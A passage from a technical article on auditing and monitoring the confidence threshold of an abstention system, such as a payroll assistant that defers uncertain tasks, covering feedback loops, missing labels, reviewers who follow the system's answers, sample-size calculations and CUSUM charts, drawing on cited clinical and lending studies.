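About 25% of AdaptNC's regions were so large that they ruled nothing out, compared with about 20% for DtACI. These regions always count as successes. If they make up a quarter of all regions and overall coverage is 90%, only about 87% of the informative regions contain the true outcome (0.65/0.75). Tumu and colleagues suggest that the robot switch to a safe backup controller whenever a region rules nothing out. The equivalent for an abstention system is a deferral, so an operator should report the answer rate and the accuracy of the answers alongside the average loss.

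## Checking whether a stable threshold is overconfident

Recalibration, cautious relaxation and continuous adjustment can all produce a threshold that stops changing and meets its error tolerance every month. This is good evidence that the threshold works for the tasks that now arrive, as judged by the labels people now supply. But the threshold can still be overconfident if users have stopped sending hard tasks, if nobody labels the deferred ones, or if the people who supply labels have started to follow the system's answers.

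### How hard tasks disappear and return

Take again the assistant that gets 5% of the easy tasks it answers wrong and 50% of the hard ones, with a score that can't tell the two kinds apart. This time, users with hard tasks leave after they get wrong answers. The operator keeps recalibrating so that wrong answers make up 5% of incoming tasks:

| Hard share of tasks | Answer rate | Wrong among answers | Loss on incoming tasks | Loss if the hard share returned to 11% |
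|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 50% | 10.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 69% | 7.3% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2% | 85% | 5.9% | 5% | 8.4% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 5.2% | 5% | 9.5% |

Every row meets the target. By the last row, the assistant answers almost everything and its answers look twice as accurate as at the start, although the assistant hasn't improved. Then a new tax rule, or a group of new employees who haven't learned to avoid the assistant, brings the hard tasks back. If hard tasks return to their old share of 11%, the loss is 9.5%, and at 30% it would be almost 18%. Small test changes to λ would not have revealed this, because the threshold is stable for the users who remain.

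Fybish and Susnjak call this a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions shrink a group's share of the data, sometimes to zero. They distinguish it from a loop in which cases still arrive but the system's decisions determine which ones enter the data, as when a lender's records contain only approved loans.

### Labels for answered tasks only

The treatment of missing labels can strongly affect which threshold is chosen, as the payroll assistant's 199 calibration cases show. At λ = 7, the assistant answers 132 questions, 9 of them wrongly, and defers 67. If nobody checks the 67 withheld drafts and the software records each as "no error", the error count stays at 9 for every lower threshold, so they all pass. The calibration rule then picks the lowest threshold, at which the assistant answers every question.

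If the operator drops the 67 deferred cases instead, the calculation at λ = 8 becomes (6 + 1)/133, or 5.3%. That fails, so λ rises to 9 or higher, and the next round has even fewer labelled cases. Depending on how the operator handles them, missing labels can therefore make the assistant answer too recklessly or defer too often to be useful.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that retraining only on accepted cases can miss the right parameter value by the whole width of the permitted range, even if nobody responds to the system. In the proof, each case has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of cases and 1 for the rest. The correct label is positive for every case. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and B and predicts a positive label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). It accepts a case if this probability is at least one half, and only accepted cases get a label.

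With labels for all cases, retraining sets θ to 0, because any higher value lowers the predicted probability for 90% of them. The model then assigns every case a probability of one half and accepts them all. But if θ starts above 0, the model accepts only cases with x = 1. These are all positive, so retraining on them raises θ to B and keeps it there.

With B = 4, the model gives a positive label a probability of 98% when x = 1 and 2% when x = −1. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.018 on the accepted cases and about 3.6 on all cases, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. More data would not help, because cases with x = −1 never get labels.

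#### Assuming the worst about missing labels

The paper's remedy keeps the real labels for accepted cases and makes a pessimistic assumption about rejected ones. For each rejected case, the operator needs an interval that contains the probability of a positive label. Retraining then uses a smooth upper bound on the loss at the worse end of this interval.

The operator obtains the intervals by assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities. In the payroll figures, 3 of the 28 answers with a score of exactly 7 are wrong, or 11%. If the error rate can change by at most 12 percentage points per score level, it is at most 23% at a score of 6 and at most 35% at a score of 5. The actual rates in the invented data are 21% and 29%, but an operator who never checked a deferred draft would not know them.

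The guarantee builds on the 2020 convergence theorem. It applies if retraining with every label would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η each round, with η below 1, and if one round of the pessimistic method ends at most κ away from where full labels would have led. The distance to the stable model then eventually falls to at most about κ/(1 − η), which is 2κ at η = 0.5 and 10κ at η = 0.9. κ is smaller when the system rejects fewer cases and when the rejected cases have narrower intervals. The theorem shows that the pessimistic method stays within this distance, but not that it settles.

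#### The lending experiment

The method was tested on simulated loan applications, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. A logistic regression accepted anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%. Each applicant's credit score then rose if their true chance of repayment was above 50% and fell if it was below. The score changed more when the model's prediction was higher. The training objective also penalized differences in average score between Black and white applicants.

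The pessimistic method came closest to the model that full labels would have produced, and its loss on the population it induced was almost the same. The average interval for rejected applicants narrowed quickly to about 10 percentage points and ended at 8. Training only on accepted applicants ended further from the full-label model. Pooling three rounds of accepted applicants, a version of Khorsandi and colleagues' approach, did no better because the older rounds were missing the same labels. A method that weights each case by its estimated chance of acceptance diverged, probably because a hard threshold gives some applicants no chance of acceptance.

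These results assume that the operator knows how fast the repayment probability can change between similar applicants. The operator cannot learn this limit from accepted cases, because two populations can be identical among the applicants the system accepts and completely different among those it rejects. So the researchers also estimated the limit from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was 0.287, almost double the true value of 0.15. Using this estimate increased the distance from the full-label model from 0.212 to 0.363, but raised the loss by only 0.001.

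Setting the limit at half its true value reduced the distance to 0.159. This is not a reason to guess low, because the true probability may then lie outside the interval and the guarantee no longer holds. The simulation had far more data per round than most abstention systems do, and the theory doesn't cover small samples.

### Labels that follow the system

Even when every task has a label, the labels can be wrong in ways that make the system look more accurate than it is. Researchers in medicine noticed this early. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the outcomes in its future data. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) found in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a risk score that already prompts treatment leads to miscalibration.

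According to HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools*, a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* described how this can spread from one model to another. Doctors adjust care in response to a model, the new outcomes enter the patients' records, and later models train on these records.

#### Simulated retraining on hospital records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed of these early simulations in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They used about 31,000 records from the MIMIC-IV hospital database to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They trained the model on the first three years of data, then retrained it on each later year up to 2019.

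In the simulation's main setting, whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the record was changed to say that the patient had died. This represents a hospital that moves a patient to palliative care on the model's advice and so causes the death. If 90% of patients would otherwise survive and the model wrongly predicts death for 19% of those, 17% of new records are changed this way. The records then show no false alarms, because each one now counts as a correct prediction, so the model can appear to improve while it gets worse.

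The choice of threshold affected how fast this happened. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a false-positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues recommend deciding what performance is clinically acceptable and then choosing the threshold that achieves it with the fewest false positives. The threshold they chose this way had a false-positive rate of 9% and performed better on average after 2002.

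One experiment compared two ways of halving the false labels. The first used a stricter threshold with a 10% false-positive rate. The second kept a 20% rate but corrected half of the resulting errors at random, and performance declined noticeably less. A stricter threshold removes only the errors near the cutoff, whereas random correction also removes some that the model makes with high confidence. Someone auditing an abstention system should therefore grade a random sample of answers, including the most confident ones.

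Finding the false labels from the data alone was much harder. The researchers tried three methods on credit data, and none did better than chance. On the hospital data, leaving out every case the model had predicted as positive worked best. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, similarly suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce bias. But this brings back the problem of missing labels, since the remaining cases are no longer a random sample.

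Except in the runs with random corrections, the simulation assumed the worst case, in which no human overruled a false alarm. How much real systems degrade depends on how many errors people correct and how many they adopt.

#### People who improve on the system

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, measured this in an experiment with 1,408 participants and analyzed data from 1,289 of them. Each participant solved ten knapsack problems, choosing from 18 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Some worked alone and others saw a recommendation from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

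Participants who worked alone reached 90.9% of the best value. With the weakest model they reached 89.4%, which was far better than the 72% the model reached by itself and not significantly worse than working alone. With the strongest model they reached 92.6%, about the same as that model by itself. If each new model learned perfectly from people's solutions, performance would rise from 72% to 89% after one round and settle at around 92%.

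This is evidence against inevitable decline, but the researchers never ran the loop, because they trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers. The task was also unusually easy to check, since the screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the recommendation, but people still sometimes submitted the worse one. Bonuses for better solutions made no measurable difference in the groups without recommendations, so an operator can't assume that paying reviewers more will make them more accurate.

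The paper's theory explains why stability is weak evidence of accuracy. In a plot of the quality of people's assisted decisions against the quality of the model that assists them, a stable point lies wherever the curve meets the diagonal. There may be several stable points, some much better than others. The model agrees with its labels at each of them, so an operator who measures only agreement can't tell a good one from a bad one.

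The same applies to the payroll staff who check the assistant's drafts. If the true loss is 8% and they miss three of every eight errors because the draft looks plausible, the measured loss is 5%. None of these experiments involved an abstention threshold or a language-model agent, so an auditor can use them to decide what to look for but not to predict how large the effect will be.

### The audit procedure

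#### Compare predicted and observed loss after every change

When the operator changes λ, calibration provides a predicted loss, called the carried-over risk. Once users have had time to adjust, the operator grades a random sample of incoming tasks to estimate the deployed risk. In the payroll example, the predicted loss after moving from λ = 7 to λ = 8 is 3.3%, but the observed loss is 7.2%.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a harmful gap. To distinguish a loss of 8% from the tolerated 5%, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual formula gives

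n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 380.

The operator raises an alarm at 27 or more errors. A 5% loss would produce 19 errors on average, and an 8% loss about 30. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting an 8% loss is slightly lower, at about 77%. Deferred tasks count as zero loss, so only the answered tasks need checking, which is about 250 at an answer rate of 66%.

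Detecting a smaller excess requires many more tasks, about 3,100 to distinguish 6% from 5%. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent. If each team contributes 20 tasks and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the number of tasks required rises from 380 to about 740.

Graders should write down their own answer before they see the draft. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions before the model's prediction for a random fraction of patients, because doing it for everyone would disrupt their work. Comparing independently graded cases with the rest shows how many errors graders overlook when they see the draft first. Independent grading takes longer and still misses errors that the grader and the assistant would both make.

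This comparison leaves out tasks that users have stopped sending. The predicted and observed losses could agree closely in every row of the table of disappearing hard tasks.

#### Keep a random group at a fixed threshold

The operator assigns some teams at random to a threshold that never changes. If the share of hard tasks stays at 11% in this group but falls to 0.5% among the other teams, the moving threshold has probably led those teams to submit fewer hard tasks. If the share falls equally in both groups, something other than the threshold is more likely to be the cause.

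The operator can also use the group's questions for a stress test, scoring them, including those the fixed threshold deferred, at the threshold used for everyone else. In the last row of the table, this test would give a loss of 9.5%, while the ordinary monthly check still gave 5%.

The main drawback is that these teams keep an outdated threshold, so the assistant may answer too few or too many of their questions. If the company sends 2,000 questions a month and 10% come from the fixed group, collecting 380 takes about two months. The comparison also fails if hard tasks disappeared before the operator set up the group, or if the group's members hear about the assistant from other teams. Hard questions from the archive can partly fill this gap if experts update the answers when the rules change.

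#### Attempt some deferred tasks under supervision

The operator selects a random share of deferred tasks, has the system attempt them, and has a person grade the results before anyone acts on them. The grades supply the labels that are missing under a hard threshold, including those needed for the pessimistic intervals described earlier. For the payroll assistant, the drafts already exist, so the only extra work is checking them. An agent that can send payments or delete files needs a simulator or a person who approves each action.

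Grading 60 drafts at a score of 6, where the true error rate is 21%, would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that these drafts are much more likely to be wrong than the average answer, but not to set a precise threshold. In tasks with several steps, we also can't see what the agent would have done after a mistake if a supervisor corrects it.

#### Track the mix of tasks

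The operator counts the tasks of each kind, as in a threshold trial, but does so every month. Because the count can cover every task, it often gives the earliest warning. If the system receives 2,000 questions a month and 11% of them are hard, that share must fall by about 2 percentage points from one month to the next before the change clearly exceeds chance.

The categories must not depend on the assistant's own confidence score, or a change in the score will look like a change in the tasks. Even good categories won't show when questions of the same type get harder, and the count omits tasks that employees handle themselves without reporting them.

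#### Read the results together

One measurement can fit several explanations, so the operator should look at how the series move relative to one another:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Loss alternates above and below target while the answer rate swings | Recalibration is oscillating |
| Answer rate rises, measured error falls and the hard share shrinks, except in the fixed group | The threshold is overconfident because hard tasks have left |
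| Hard share changes equally in both groups | An outside change |
| Ordinary grading shows falling error but independent grading doesn't | Graders have begun to follow the system |
| Observed loss exceeds the prediction after each reduction in λ | Users send harder tasks when the system answers more |

A rising answer rate and a falling error rate can mean either that the model has improved or that the threshold is overconfident. Testing the system on the fixed group's tasks or on archived hard tasks shows which is true. An improved model makes fewer errors on those tasks too, whereas a system with an overconfident threshold makes more.

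### Monitoring between audits

If the 380-task test were repeated every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 46%, even if the loss stayed at 5%. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by adding up the evidence of a change over time and comparing the total with a limit chosen for the whole monitoring period.

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) develops such a chart for clinical models that predict what will happen to a patient under standard care. When the predicted risk is high, clinicians often give extra treatment, which may prevent the outcome, so nobody can check the prediction. The remaining evidence comes from patients who received only standard care, and most of them have low predicted risk. An abstention system has a similar gap because it defers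 the tasks it is most likely to get wrong.

Their solution is to monitor how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk instead of the overall error rate. The overall rate changes whenever the mix of untreated patients changes, but the rate at a given predicted risk need not. The method is valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened under standard care.
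- Untreated patients may differ from others with the same predicted risk, but the size of that difference stays constant over time.

For the payroll assistant, this means tracking the error rate at each score. The conditions fail if staff increasingly take over questions that look tricky for reasons the score doesn't capture. A chart of these error rates doesn't replace the count of tasks, because if the score separates hard tasks from easy ones, the hard tasks can all disappear without changing the error rate at a given score.

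*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that the choice of what to monitor determines which data are sufficient. To learn how often the assistant would be wrong if it answered, an operator needs either assumptions like these or data from an intervention. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses intervention tests to detect whether predictions change outcomes.

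#### How trust delays detection

Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians with low, medium and high trust in the model. The more clinicians trusted the model, the more closely their treatment decisions followed the predicted risk. The model then became less accurate, most of all for patients with the highest predicted risk. The researchers measured how soon each method raised an alarm.

Higher trust generally delayed detection because it left fewer high-risk patients untreated, and those patients would have revealed the problem. If clinicians treat half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50%, they would leave 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% untreated in the medium-trust setting, but only about 0.6% in the high-trust setting.

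The new chart detected the change much more often than the alternatives at low and medium trust, and about as often as a Bayesian method at high trust. A third method, which gave more weight to the rare untreated high-risk patients, never detected the change at high trust, even though the researchers supplied the exact treatment probabilities. Higher trust did not delay detection in every simulation, so its effect depends on where the model's errors increase.

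Trust in an abstention system could cause a similar delay. Employees who trust the assistant are less likely to check its answers, so they report fewer of its errors. Grading randomly selected cases avoids this problem because the selection doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error.

Retraining can also delay an alarm. In the simulations, a continually updated model recovered quickly from a small change, often before there was enough evidence to trigger the chart's alarm. After a large change, it adapted too slowly to make much difference. An operator who recalibrates automatically should therefore chart the threshold λ as well as the error rate, since the error rate may stay steady even when λ changes a lot.

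#### The nausea model

Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to records of 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anesthesia. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients as a baseline, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The researchers suggest that the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs may have changed, that different types of patients may have had surgery during the pandemic, or that exposure to the virus may have affected patients' overall health.

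When they instead retrained the model continually and started monitoring in October 2020, the chart detected no loss of calibration. The model also got better at ranking patients by risk, but its area under the curve rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its predicted risks could therefore match the observed rates even though it barely distinguished patients who would be ill from those who wouldn't. A confidence score with the same weakness could pass a calibration check and still be a poor basis for deciding which tasks to defer.
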